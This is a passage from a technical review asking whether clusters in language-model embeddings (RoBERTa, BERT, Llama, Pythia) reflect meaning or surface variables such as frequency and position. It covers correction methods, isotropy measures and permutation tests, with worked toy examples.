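| Gordon and colleagues | Responses of Pythia-14M's components | Communities in a nearest-neighbour graph, 510 clusters | Labels from Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed by hand | None, though some comparisons hold the token fixed |

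Ward's method starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared error. Khatir and colleagues linked each token to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and looked for communities, which are groups of tokens with more links among themselves than chance would produce. They found 7 communities in Llama 3 when they used 100 neighbours per token and 32,535 when they used 6.

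### Groups that surface variables would struggle to produce

RoBERTa's 200 clusters include ones for countries, time zones, body parts and American sports teams. Frequency alone can't explain a cluster made up mostly of countries. If 100 of the model's 50,265 tokens named countries and clusters depended only on frequency, a cluster of 250 tokens would contain an average of 0.5 country names. It would contain only five even if country names were ten times as concentrated in that frequency range.

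Capital letters can't fully explain the clusters either. One cluster centres on *horrible*, *disgusting* and *terrible*, another on *fantastic*, *amazing* and *magnificent*. All six are whole-word, lower-case adjectives that differ mainly in whether they are pleasant. In the *horrible* cluster, 79 percent of the rated words scored below 4 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, compared with 18 percent of all rated words. Another cluster contains *smell*, *scent* and *aroma*, which are not spelled alike.

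Hidden states provide a cleaner test because a word has the same frequency in every context. In *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, Thompson and Mimno (2020) ran k-means on hidden states from 1,000 Wikipedia articles, after removing the most common and the rarest words. In BERT, *metal* appeared in one cluster with *electron* and *atomic* and in another with *jazz* and *punk*. Frequency and subword status can't explain this split. But clusters from GPT-2's last layer mostly repeated the overall word distribution, and RoBERTa's were poor throughout.

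Dalvi and colleagues found a similar split among decimal numbers in BERT, with percentages in one cluster and sums of money in another. They kept only words that occurred 2 to 10 times in about five million tokens. The most common word was therefore at most five times as frequent as the rarest, so frequency can explain little of the clustering. Few other studies control frequency this tightly, but the results don't cover common words.

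Khatir and colleagues tested whether numbers are in order. In ALBERT, 96 percent of the years from 1816 to 2021 were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after. Random neighbours within this group would give about 0.02 percent. Frequency could contribute, because recent years tend to occur more often and adjacent years have similar counts. But numbers up to 100 scored 89 percent, even though round numbers like 50 are more common than 49 or 51. (The stated definition of their strictest score, which uses only the single nearest neighbour, caps it at about 50 percent. They report 86 percent for years, so they must have calculated it differently.)

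They also compared the nearest neighbours of the 20,603 tokens that Llama 3 and T5 have in common. The 3-billion-parameter versions of the two models shared 66 percent of each token's three nearest neighbours. Frequency is unlikely to explain this overlap, since many tokens have nearly the same frequency and the models were trained on different data.

Many of these neighbours may just be other forms of the same word. In a small BERT model, *electricity* was closest to *electrical*, *electrified*, *electrically* and *electrification*, according to *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025). This is still some evidence that the embeddings reflect meaning. If each of these words is a single token, the model receives a number for it, not its letters, so the similarity must have come from the contexts the words appear in and not directly from their shared spelling.

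Comparisons with human categories also support the view that clusters reflect meaning. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) clustered 1,049 items by their embeddings in a range of language models and found significant agreement between the clusters and human-defined categories. Clusters from Word2Vec and GloVe matched those categories about as well as clusters from the best recent models, so this kind of grouping does not require a large model.

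### Groups that surface variables could produce

Clusters often depend on both what tokens mean and how they are written. RoBERTa has two clusters of common first names, both centred on names such as *John* and *Michael*. The tokens nearest the centre have a leading space in one cluster but not in the other. Colours and flavours also form two clusters, one with capitalized words like *Blue* and *Chocolate* and the other with lower-case words like *purple* and *chocolate*.

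In other clusters, the proposed meaning is doubtful. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* sets aside 74 of the 200 clusters as symbols, word parts or very small groups, and lists 67 as clear examples of shared meaning. One of the 67, labelled "high register terms", centres on *esteem*, *terrorism*, *abortion*, *commerce* and *significant*. All five tokens lack the space that normally comes before a word, a feature that connects them better than the label does. The same is true of the cluster labelled "reports and text", which centres on *Researchers*, *Reporting*, *Investigators*, *Read* and *Update*.

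The ratings test has a related weakness. For each cluster, the study compared its words' ratings with those of 100,000 random sets of the same size. Of the 200 clusters, 60 were unusual in how concrete their words were, 36 in the age at which people learn them and 27 in how pleasant they were. These counts are too high to be due to chance, but frequency and grammar might explain them. As the study notes, the age at which people learn a word correlates with its frequency. Concreteness depends on grammar, so a cluster of adverbs ending in *-ly* would be unusually abstract whatever the adverbs meant. The 27 clusters with unusual pleasantness are better evidence, because pleasantness is less related to frequency and grammar.

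Dalvi and colleagues report that 87 percent of the clusters their annotators judged were meaningful. Their definition of meaningful is broad, however, and includes words that begin with *anti* and words from a certain position in a sentence. They also checked all 1,000 last-layer clusters automatically, counting a match if at least 90 percent of a cluster's tokens had a given property:

| Property | Matching clusters |
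|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalization | 229 |
| Semantic tag | 96 |
| Category in WordNet | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequence | 20 |

These counts probably understate the role of meaning, because a group like German footballers has no matching category in WordNet. Capitalization also correlates with meaning, since English capitalizes names. The 35 first-word clusters are the clearest effect of position. They appeared only in the last layers, although BERT adds position vectors at the input.

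In the embedding layer, words clustered mainly by shared letter sequences. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to the splitting of words into pieces. Their method probably strengthened the effect, because they averaged the embeddings of each split word's pieces, which draws words with a shared piece together. Most words as rare as the ones they kept would have been split.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) applied the same procedure to models that classify sentences, and included the special token that stands for the whole sentence. A "latent concept" in that study can consist only of copies of this token.

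Selection can also make clusters look purer than they are. Khatir and colleagues checked name clusters against a database, but only those in which at least 70 percent of the tokens were common names in some country. They then assigned each cluster the country with the best score. These two steps partly explain the high precision. They also note that the vocabulary has enough English names to form separate communities, while less frequent names share communities with places from the same region. A cluster's boundaries can therefore depend on how many tokens a language has, even if the cluster contains only names.

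The number of clusters also affects what they contain. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives examples from the output embeddings of OLMoE, an open model. With 10 to 100 clusters, these are word stems, three-digit numbers and capitalized fragments. With 1,000 to 5,000, they are topics such as economics, bees and supernatural beings. Khatir and colleagues also found groups of word pieces and number symbols at their coarsest setting, but their clusters followed word forms more closely at the finest setting. At that setting, a cluster in T5 held 3.4 tokens on average, and 80 percent of the tokens that exist in several capitalizations shared a cluster with their counterparts. Someone who tried only one number of clusters could conclude that the embeddings reflect mainly word form or mainly topic.

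Filtering the vocabulary is a simple way to control for subword status. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) kept only whole words before dividing several models' embeddings into 40 clusters. However, the whole words still differ in frequency.

Token vectors can form orderly clusters even if they contain no meaning. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) made token vectors from images of the characters and kept them fixed during training. In a plot, the vectors formed prominent clusters by token length, because longer tokens produce denser images.

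### Clusters of similar responses

Gordon and colleagues clustered tokens by which parts of the model their prediction depends on. They made many small changes to the weights of one component at a time, such as an attention head, and calculated

susceptibility = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

where L is the model's overall loss, ΔL is the rise in that loss, ℓ is the loss on one token in its context, and Cov is the covariance over all the changes. Suppose one change has no effect and another raises the overall loss by 0.2. If the second change raises the loss on a particular token by 1.0, the token's susceptibility is −0.04. If the token's loss stays the same, its susceptibility is 0.01. To a first approximation, the susceptibility also measures how the component would respond if that token became slightly more common in that context in the training data.

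Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text. Each token in context has 32 susceptibilities, one for each component of Pythia-14M in their analysis. Their algorithm discarded the large, dense region in the middle, and the 510 clusters it found contain about 64 percent of the tokens.

Some of these clusters separate different uses of one token. The token *00* falls into one cluster when it gives the minutes in a time and into another when it follows *0x* in computer code, although its frequency and subword status are the same in both cases. Other clusters group different tokens, such as *thus*, *therefore* and *hence*, or the names of months and seasons.

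Many clusters are narrower than this. Gordon and colleagues list 22 fixed phrases that each have their own cluster, including *States* after *United*, *on* after *based* and *lot* after *a*. They expected such clusters because the simplest pattern a model can learn is that one word nearly always follows another. The examples in such a cluster share a token and the word before it, a pattern that is useful for prediction but is hardly a concept.

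The average token entropy across all clusters was 1.23, equivalent to about 2.3 equally common tokens if the unit is bits, or 3.4 if it is nats. Token identity therefore accounts for much of the clustering. The source of the text also influences the clusters, many of which come almost entirely from a set of automatically generated mathematics problems.

About half of the clusters, 259 of 510, matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The matches suggest that the patterns are real, but they don't show that the patterns are semantic, because such features can also respond to a single token or punctuation mark. The clusters also stayed together when Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

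### Why meaning and frequency are correlated

Frequency and meaning would be correlated even if training had no effect on the geometry, because what a word means affects how often people use it. Function words such as *the*, *of* and *and* express grammatical relations that almost every sentence needs, so they are the most common words as well as a natural group by meaning and grammar. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) divided a vocabulary into 16 clusters. The largest made up 16.5 percent of the text, and its most common members were *the*, *of*, *in* and *a*. Because these words are both frequent and grammatically similar, it could be a frequency cluster or a grammatical one.

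Among nouns, general words tend to be more common than specific ones. A writer can usually call a whippet a dog, but most dogs are not whippets, so *dog* can be used more often. One exception is *mammal*, which is more general than *dog* but less common, because people usually name things at a middle level of detail. Common words also tend to have more senses. Frequency varies by topic too. Most words for close family members are common, while most names of chemical compounds are rare.

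The four-word example avoided this problem because it had a common and a rare word for each meaning. Suppose the words were instead *dog* and *cat*, both common, and *landau* and *hansom*, two rare words for carriages. Splitting them by frequency or by meaning would give the same two groups, and no clustering algorithm could show which variable was responsible.

A narrow range of frequencies in a cluster therefore doesn't prove that frequency produced it. Words that break the correlation, such as the rare function word *whilst* and the frequent noun *people*, are more informative. If *whilst* clusters with *while* and *although*, the cluster follows grammar or meaning. If it clusters with unrelated rare nouns, frequency is the better explanation.

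### Results that would decide between the explanations

A study of BERT shows what to report. Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, clustered different uses of the same word to find its senses. They then compared the clusters with the senses that human annotators had identified, and also with the word's form (for example, singular or plural) and its place in the sentence. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The English results were:

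| Clusters compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, dictionary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human senses | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Word form | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Place in sentence | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For the last column, they replaced the word with its dictionary form in every sentence. This removed most of the clusters' agreement with word form and slightly raised their agreement with word sense. Even in the last layer, the original clusters matched differences in form, such as *plane* and *planes*, more closely than differences in sense, such as an aircraft and a flat surface. The word's position in the sentence hardly mattered, though the test distinguished only the first three words, the last three and everything between.

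Laicher and colleagues also calculated how well the human-annotated senses agreed with each surface variable. This baseline matters because senses and surface variables are naturally correlated. For example, if a word's plural mostly has one sense, even a perfect clustering by sense would partly follow word form.

Each of the four main studies would need different additional results. For RoBERTa, the ratings test should compare each cluster with random sets of words that have the same frequency and part of speech. If the *horrible* cluster were still unusually unpleasant, as seems likely, neither frequency nor part of speech could explain it. Many of the 60 clusters with unusual concreteness might no longer differ from the random sets.

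Khatir and colleagues would need to report token frequencies for their name communities and check whether rare English names cluster with common English names or with rare names from elsewhere. For the comparison between models, they could count how many shared neighbours are only other forms of the same word.

Dalvi and colleagues controlled frequency but not the number of pieces per word. Repeating the clustering with only unsplit words would show how many of the shared-letter clusters come from averaging the pieces. The share of annotated clusters with a semantic label would also be more informative than the 87 percent figure.

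The most useful addition to the work on susceptibility clusters would be a measure of how closely all 510 clusters match token identity, frequency, position in the context and source of the text. Gordon and colleagues could then cluster the uses of one token at a time, within one kind of text, to see which distinctions remain.

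## Removing frequency and position from the vectors

A researcher who suspects that clusters follow frequency or position can try to remove these variables from the vectors and cluster again. The usual corrections are short calculations that need no further training. In the table, μ is the mean of all the vectors and *f* is a token's frequency.

| Correction | Steps | Works if | Can also remove |
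|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | Subtract μ from every vector | All vectors share the same shift | From cosines, anything most of the sample has in common, such as a topic |
| All-but-the-top | Center, then delete the *D* principal components with the most variance | Surface variables dominate those components | Any strong distinction in meaning |
| Whitening | Center, then divide each principal component by its standard deviation | High variance comes from surface variables | The greater weight of strong distinctions in meaning |
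| Frequency-weighted whitening | Whiten, but weight each token by *f* when calculating the mean and variances | Common tokens should count for less | Differences among common tokens, relative to rare ones |
| Standardizing | Center, then divide each original coordinate by its standard deviation | A few large coordinates hold the surface variable | Meaning in the same coordinates |
| Subtracting position | Subtract the positional component for each hidden state's position | Position adds the same vector to every token | Content that usually occurs at that position |
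| Regression on log frequency | Fit each coordinate as a + b log *f* and keep what the fit leaves over | Frequency has a linear effect | Meaning that correlates with frequency |

The four toy words show how much the results differ. *Dog* is at (4, 1), *car* at (4, −1), *whippet* at (0, 1) and *landau* at (0, −1), so the gap between common and rare words is 4 and the gap between animals and vehicles is 2. For the weighted version, *dog* and *car* each make up 45 percent of the text, and *whippet* and *landau* each make up 5 percent.

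| Correction | Frequency gap | Meaning gap |
|---|---|---|
| None, or centering | 4 | 2 |
| Frequency-weighted whitening | 3.3 | 2 |
| Whitening, or standardizing | 2 | 2 |
| All-but-the-top with D = 1, or regression on log frequency | 0 | 2 |

With two clusters, k-means splits the points across the wider gap, so only the corrections in the last row make it group the animals together. All-but-the-top succeeds here because frequency has the most variance. If the gaps were 2 for frequency and 4 for meaning, it would remove the meaning coordinate and keep the frequency one. Regression uses the token counts, so it would still remove the frequency coordinate.

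Standardizing narrows the frequency gap only because frequency has its own coordinate. If the four points are rotated by 45 degrees, frequency and meaning are spread equally over both coordinates, and the ratio of the frequency gap to the meaning gap stays at 4 to 2 after standardizing. Standardizing mainly corrects outlier dimensions.

### The mean and the top components

All-but-the-top comes from Mu and Viswanath, who suggest deleting about one component for every 100 coordinates. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) tested this method and other corrections on five models that produce one vector for a whole text. Deleting the top component changed the average score over several hundred tasks by between −0.02 and +0.87 percentage points, depending on the model. Centering alone and deleting a random direction each made almost no difference. Whitening lowered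 every model's score, by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

Whitening probably does harm because it gives every direction the same variance. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, even if it is mostly noise, then counts as much as one with a standard deviation of 1.

Ren and colleagues also tried deleting the direction of the mean vector instead of the top component. The two directions had a cosine below 0.1 in three of the five models, but the scores after deleting one or the other differed by at most 0.18 points. A better score is therefore not enough to tell which direction caused the problem or what that direction encoded.

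In a larger test, deleting the mean direction clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened it for none. But Ren and colleagues added models with long mean vectors after seeing early results, so the benefit is probably smaller for a typical model.

### Whitening weighted by frequency

The ordinary mean of an embedding table gives *the* and *isotropy* equal weight, although *the* occurs more than a million times as often. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue that every average in the calculation should weight words by frequency. They tested this on STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The scores are correlations with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

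| | No correction | Unweighted whitening | Frequency-weighted whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.17 | 52.21 | 66.92 |
| Word2Vec | 56.98 | 56.03 | 66.50 |
| BERT | 63.75 | 60.53 | 64.91 |
| RoBERTa | 60.75 | 61.31 | 65.59 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, the weighted version is ordinary whitening of hidden states from running text, because common words already appear there many times. To get the unweighted scores, Yokoi and colleagues had to scale down the contribution of common words.

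The corrected word vectors still encode frequency, so these gains don't come from removing it. In the four-word example, weighted whitening moves *dog* to (0.33, 1) and *whippet* to (−3, 1). The weighted mean lies close to the common words, so they end up with short vectors and the rare words with long ones. Yokoi and colleagues found the same pattern among GloVe's 500 most frequent words, where the less frequent ones had longer vectors after the correction. The difference in length helps when comparing sentences by averaging their word vectors, because a rare word such as *isotropy* then affects the average more than *the* does. But k-means can still group the word vectors by frequency.

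### What remains after subtracting position

Subtracting the positional component gives every position the same average, but the vectors can still vary more at one position than at another. In the earlier example with two texts of two tokens each, the subtraction leaves 3 and 5 in text A, and 7 and 5 in text B. Both positions now average 5, but the first tokens are each 2 away from that average, while the second tokens are equal to it. With three clusters, k-means would put the second tokens together and leave each first token by itself.

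The subtraction can also remove meaning. If every text in a collection is a recipe that begins with its ingredients, the average hidden state at early positions partly reflects food words, and subtracting it removes some of what those words have in common. Estimating the average from many kinds of text, or from texts cut at random points, reduces this problem.

### When meaning correlates with frequency

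Regressing log frequency out of each coordinate removes all linear correlation with it in the data used for the fit, but non-linear effects can survive. In BERT, for example, the hidden states of common words spread more widely than those of rare words, and the regression shifts each word's hidden states without changing their spread.

A more basic problem is that regressing out frequency also removes meaning when the two are correlated. If the correlation is *r*, the regression removes a share *r*² of the variance in meaning, or 36 percent when *r* is 0.6.

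The loss can also distort what remains. Suppose a table contains 50 animals, of which 40 are common words, and 50 vehicles, of which 10 are common. One coordinate encodes meaning, with animals at 1 and vehicles at −1. If common words count as 1 and rare words as −1, meaning and frequency have a correlation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The regression therefore subtracts 0.6 from the meaning coordinate of every common word and adds 0.6 to that of every rare word:

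| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 common animals | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 rare animals | 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 common vehicles | −1 | −1.6 |
| 40 rare vehicles | −1 | −0.4 |

The variance falls from 1 to 0.64, as expected. All the animals had the same value before the correction, but the common animals are now closer to the rare vehicles, at a distance of 0.8, than to the rare animals, at 1.2. The regression has cancelled the frequency difference between categories by creating one within each category.

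Adding the category as a second predictor would prevent this, because the fit would then assign none of the difference in meaning to frequency. But the researcher would have to know the categories before clustering, so this doesn't help when the aim is to discover them. No correction can remove all information about frequency and keep all information about meaning, because as long as the vectors perfectly encode the difference between animals and vehicles, that difference can be used to predict frequency with a correlation of 0.6.

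### Frequency directions in the output embeddings

Another approach uses the output embeddings to find the directions related to frequency. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) took text vectors from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and scored every vocabulary token against them. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly common ones such as *the* and *a*, whatever the text was about.

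Wu and colleagues then solved for the hidden state whose token scores best match the logarithms of the token frequencies. They used a singular value decomposition to split the output embedding matrix into directions, ordered by how far the embeddings extend along them. They deleted these directions from the fitted hidden state one at a time and measured how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Deleting directions at either end of the order changed the scores most, so their correction, EmbedFilter, deletes both ends and keeps the middle.

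The directions in which the embeddings extend least had a larger effect on common tokens than the directions in which they extend most. Deleting only the top directions of the output table would leave the directions with the larger effect in place.

When half of the directions were kept and the prompt repeated the input text, the average score for clustering texts rose from 30.2 to 36.9 in the Qwen model and from 38.9 to 42.6 in the Llama model. Classification also improved slightly. When only an eighth were kept, clustering was still better than without the filter, but classification fell below its original level in both models. The stronger filter evidently removed information that the classifiers needed.

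Control experiments with the Qwen model show that the choice of directions matters. Keeping a random half of the coordinates lowered the average score, and deleting the middle directions instead of the ends gave the worst result.

The deleted directions may not encode only frequency. The fit has no constant term, although the logarithms of token frequencies are all negative, averaging about −12 with a standard deviation of about 1 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law. The fitted hidden state could therefore partly reflect the mean output embedding instead of differences in frequency. But Wu and colleagues also found that deleting the end directions affected rare and random tokens much less, which suggests that the directions do partly encode frequency.

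### Removing directions cluster by cluster

All-but-the-top assumes that the same directions dominate everywhere. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, found that hidden states form clusters with different dominant directions, and corrected each cluster separately:

1. Cluster the hidden states with k-means.
2. Subtract each cluster's own mean from its members.
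3. Find the principal components within each cluster and delete the top ones.

For BERT, the cluster-wise method used 27 clusters and deleted 12 components from each. BERT's STS-B score was 47.4 without correction, 65.5 after deleting 15 components from all hidden states together, and 66.0 with the cluster-wise method, so nearly all of the gain came from the global correction. Correcting each cluster separately helped more on some other datasets, raising BERT's STS 2013 score from 70.4 to 75.7. It also raised GPT-2's STS-B score from 55.7 to 62.3.

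Rajaee and Pilehvar also examined what the deleted directions encoded. Many clusters consisted of punctuation or function words, and the top directions in these clusters reflected sentence structure. To test this, they used 200 groups of six sentences with the same structure but different meanings. The nearest neighbours of a full stop, a comma, *the* or *of* often came from sentences in the same group before the correction, and less often after it.

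For verbs, the dominant information was tense. They measured the average distance between occurrences of the same verb in a collection with labelled word senses:

| | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tense, same meaning | 13.44 | 10.31 | 5.89 | 4.78 |
| Same tense, different meaning | 14.24 | 10.50 | 6.31 | 5.00 |
| Different tense, same meaning | 14.87 | 10.32 | 6.86 | 4.89 |

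In uncorrected BERT, a change of tense added 1.43 to the distance and a change of meaning only 0.80. After the correction, tense added 0.01 and meaning 0.19, so meaning now affects the distance more than tense does, as Rajaee and Pilehvar intended. But the correction also removed about three quarters of the extra distance due to meaning, while distances overall fell by only about a quarter.

The evidence about frequency is weaker. Rajaee and Pilehvar report that the deleted directions partly encoded frequency, and their plots show less of a frequency pattern after the correction, but they give no measurement.

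Clustering the corrected vectors again is also risky, because the second step moves all the clusters to the same centre. If the first clustering separates the four toy words by frequency, this step puts *dog* and *whippet* at the same point, which is ideal. If it separates them by meaning, the step erases the difference between animals and vehicles and leaves only the difference in frequency. The method is safe only if the first clusters follow surface variables, and the researcher may not know whether they do.

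### The reversal after fine-tuning

In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar applied the same corrections to models before and after fine-tuning on STS-B. The fine-tuning trained each model so that the cosine between two sentence vectors matched the human rating. The baselines for the pretrained models differ from those in the first study, so only scores within this table are comparable:

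| | BERT, pretrained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pretrained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.14 | 84.41 | 33.99 | 81.08 |
| Centering | 59.70 | 84.94 | 37.66 | 81.34 |
| Centering each cluster | 67.73 | 80.10 | 60.32 | 76.03 |
| Global removal | 69.20 | 82.14 | 65.99 | 79.71 |
| Cluster-wise removal | 74.01 | 64.43 | 73.86 | 60.96 |

Cluster-wise removal gave the best scores for the pretrained models but the worst for the fine-tuned ones. In plots of the fine-tuned hidden states, the regions of similar frequency had already faded, so the correction had little frequency information left to remove. The dominant directions now encoded information the model needed for the task. Deleting the weakest 700 of BERT's 768 directions lowered the score only to 82.93, whereas deleting the strongest 12 lowered it to 82.14.

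A direction can therefore dominate because of a surface variable in one version of a model and because of meaning in another. Before deleting it, a researcher needs to check how it relates to frequency and position in that version.

### Measuring how evenly vectors are spread

Many studies judge a correction by whether it makes the vectors more isotropic, meaning more evenly spread, but the result depends on the measure. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) showed that the mean strongly affects two common measures, the average cosine between random vectors and the partition score (the ratio of exponential sums that Yu and colleagues used). A cloud centred on the origin can have 75 times as much variance in one direction as in another and still have an average cosine near zero. Centering can therefore make vectors look isotropic without changing their spread.

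Their alternative, IsoScore, uses only the variances along the principal components. If these are v(1) to v(n), the steps of the algorithm simplify to

IsoScore = ((Σ v(i))² / Σ v(i)² − 1) / (n − 1)

The score is 1 if all the variances are equal and 0 if only one direction has any variance. The hidden states of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT scored below 0.18 in every layer. Later layers were not clearly less isotropic than earlier ones, contrary to what average cosines had suggested.

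Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) point out in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* that IsoScore is too low for small samples. A sample of 700 points from a perfectly even cloud in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.48. The paper proposes a version that stabilises the estimate with variances from a larger sample.

They also question whether isotropy is worth pursuing. When they fine-tuned three BERT-like models on nine tasks, a penalty that made the hidden states less isotropic slightly improved most results. A penalty on the average cosine, like the one Gao and colleagues used in training, mainly moved the mean and left IsoScore below 0.01.

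Even an accurate measure of isotropy doesn't show whether a correction has kept the meaning. The four toy words have an IsoScore of 0.47. Whitening raises the score to 1 and deleting the frequency coordinate lowers it to 0, but only the deletion makes k-means group the animals together.

### Whether isotropic vectors can form clusters

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy conflicts with clear clusters. They measure clusters by the silhouette score. If *a* is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

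(b − a) / max(a, b)

A high score requires members of a cluster to be close together, but in their derivation isotropy requires every pair of points to be far apart, even within a cluster. They add that a linear classifier works best when each class collapses to a single point, so training one should make the vectors less isotropic.

Their experimental results are consistent with this. They adjusted existing sentence and word vectors to improve classification on four datasets. As training went on, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell, and the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

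However, the general claim is too strong. IsoScore compares variances with one another, so a high score doesn't require large distances. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation leaves out the term that makes this comparison. For example, four tight clusters at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a silhouette close to 1 and an IsoScore of 1.

Isotropy and tight clustering do conflict when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions. The centres of *k* clusters differ along at most k − 1 directions. If each cluster is very tight, nearly all the variance lies along those directions, and IsoScore in *n* dimensions can't be much higher than (k − 2)/(n − 1). For 20 clusters in 768 dimensions, that is 0.023. Whitening such vectors would fill the remaining 749 directions by greatly magnifying the small variations within clusters. This limit disappears when there are more clusters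 than dimensions, as with the 1,000 clusters in Dalvi and colleagues' work on BERT.

### Better scores and semantic clusters

Much of the evidence for these corrections comes from sentence similarity tasks, but a correction can improve scores on these tasks without making clusters reflect meaning better. Mickus and colleagues note that the task needs graded scores, whereas clusters make similarity jump suddenly. A correction might therefore raise the score by breaking up clusters, including those based on meaning. Mickus and colleagues suggest this might also explain the reversal after fine-tuning, if the fine-tuned models had learned to solve the task by sorting sentences into clusters.

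*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* reports that making the hidden states more isotropic raised similarity scores and reduced frequency bias. These are separate results, and neither shows whether the remaining clusters follow meaning, since grammar, tense or sentence structure could still explain them.

A more direct test compares the clusters with human categories. Mu and Viswanath clustered nouns such as *bear* and *city* before and after applying all-but-the-top, and measured purity, the share of words placed in the right category. For Word2Vec, purity rose on all three datasets, from 54.4 to 57.7 percent, from 75.0 to 84.1 and from 72.0 to 81.7. For GloVe, it rose by 1.2 points on one dataset and did not change on the other two.

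Sentence similarity gives the opposite ranking. When Yokoi and colleagues applied all-but-the-top to the same two kinds of vectors, GloVe's STS-B score rose from 46.17 to 54.28, while Word2Vec's stayed at 56.98. The two studies may have used different settings. Still, a reader relying on the STS-B scores would conclude that the correction helps only GloVe, when it was Word2Vec's clusters that moved closer to human categories.

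## Testing whether a cluster reflects meaning

Any correction that alters the vectors can remove information about meaning along with information about frequency or position. A researcher can avoid this by clustering the unaltered vectors and then checking whether the clusters still reflect meaning among tokens with similar frequency, subword status and position.

### The procedure

1. Record the surface variables of every item. For a token, these are its log frequency, its subword status, its capitalization and whether it begins with a space. For a hidden state, add its position in the text.
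2. Take meaning labels from a source that doesn't depend on the clusters, such as WordNet.
3. Train a classifier to predict each item's cluster from the surface variables alone, and test it on items it has not seen. Then add the meaning labels and see how much the predictions improve.
4. Divide the items into groups with similar surface variables, and compare clusters with meaning labels inside each group.
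5. Shuffle the meaning labels within each group many times, and count how often the shuffled labels match the clusters at least as well as the real ones.
6. Repeat with other random seeds, layers and numbers of clusters.

The fifth step gives a p-value:

p = (1 + shuffles that match at least as well) / (1 + all shuffles)

With only 20 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, so a researcher needs hundreds or thousands.

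Shuffling meaning labels over the whole vocabulary would break their link to frequency as well as to clusters, so a pure frequency cluster could look meaningful. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that preserves the link to the confounding variable by making some rearrangements more likely than others. A simpler method is to shuffle only among tokens that share a value of the confounding variable. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this is valid when the variable takes separate values, such as whole word or continuation piece.

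### Animals and tools

Suppose a researcher clusters 200 frequent tokens (150 animal names and 50 tool names) together with 200 rare tokens (50 animal names and 150 tool names). Cluster A takes 90 percent of the frequent tokens and 10 percent of the rare ones, regardless of meaning. Cluster B takes the rest. The odds ratio in the table is the ratio of animal names to tool names in A divided by the same ratio in B, so an odds ratio of 1 means that the clusters don't differ in meaning.

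| | Animals in A | Tools in A | Animals in B | Tools in B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 140 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 5.4 |
| Frequent tokens | 135 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Rare tokens | 5 | 15 | 45 | 135 | 1 |

Frequency alone predicts a token's cluster with 90 percent accuracy, and within each frequency group, a token's meaning makes no difference to which cluster it falls in. A researcher might still label the clusters "animals" and "tools", because 70 percent of the tokens in each cluster fit its label.

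Shuffling the labels within the two frequency groups puts 140 animals in A on average, which equals the real count, so more than half of the shuffles match the clusters at least as well as the real labels do. Shuffling over all 400 tokens instead gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, which makes the real count look like overwhelming evidence of meaning.

A cluster can also reflect both frequency and meaning. Suppose cluster A still contains 180 frequent and 20 rare tokens, but 145 of the frequent ones and 10 of the rare ones are animals. The odds ratios are now 12.4 among frequent tokens and 3.5 among rare ones, and the total of 155 animals is almost 6 standard deviations above the shuffled average. But adding meaning to the classifier in step 3 would not raise its accuracy above 90 percent, because the best guess is still A for every frequent token and B for every rare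 one. Only the predicted probabilities would improve. Accuracy in step 3 can therefore stay the same even when meaning has a real effect that steps 4 and 5 detect.

### Choosing groups and settings

Frequency is close to continuous, so the researcher has to decide how wide each frequency group should be. Animal words may still be more frequent than tool words within a wide group, while a narrow group may have too few tokens to detect anything. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, studied groups chosen to fit the data. The choice may use the confounding variable, here frequency, but not the two variables under test, so a researcher should fix the groups before looking at clusters or meaning labels.

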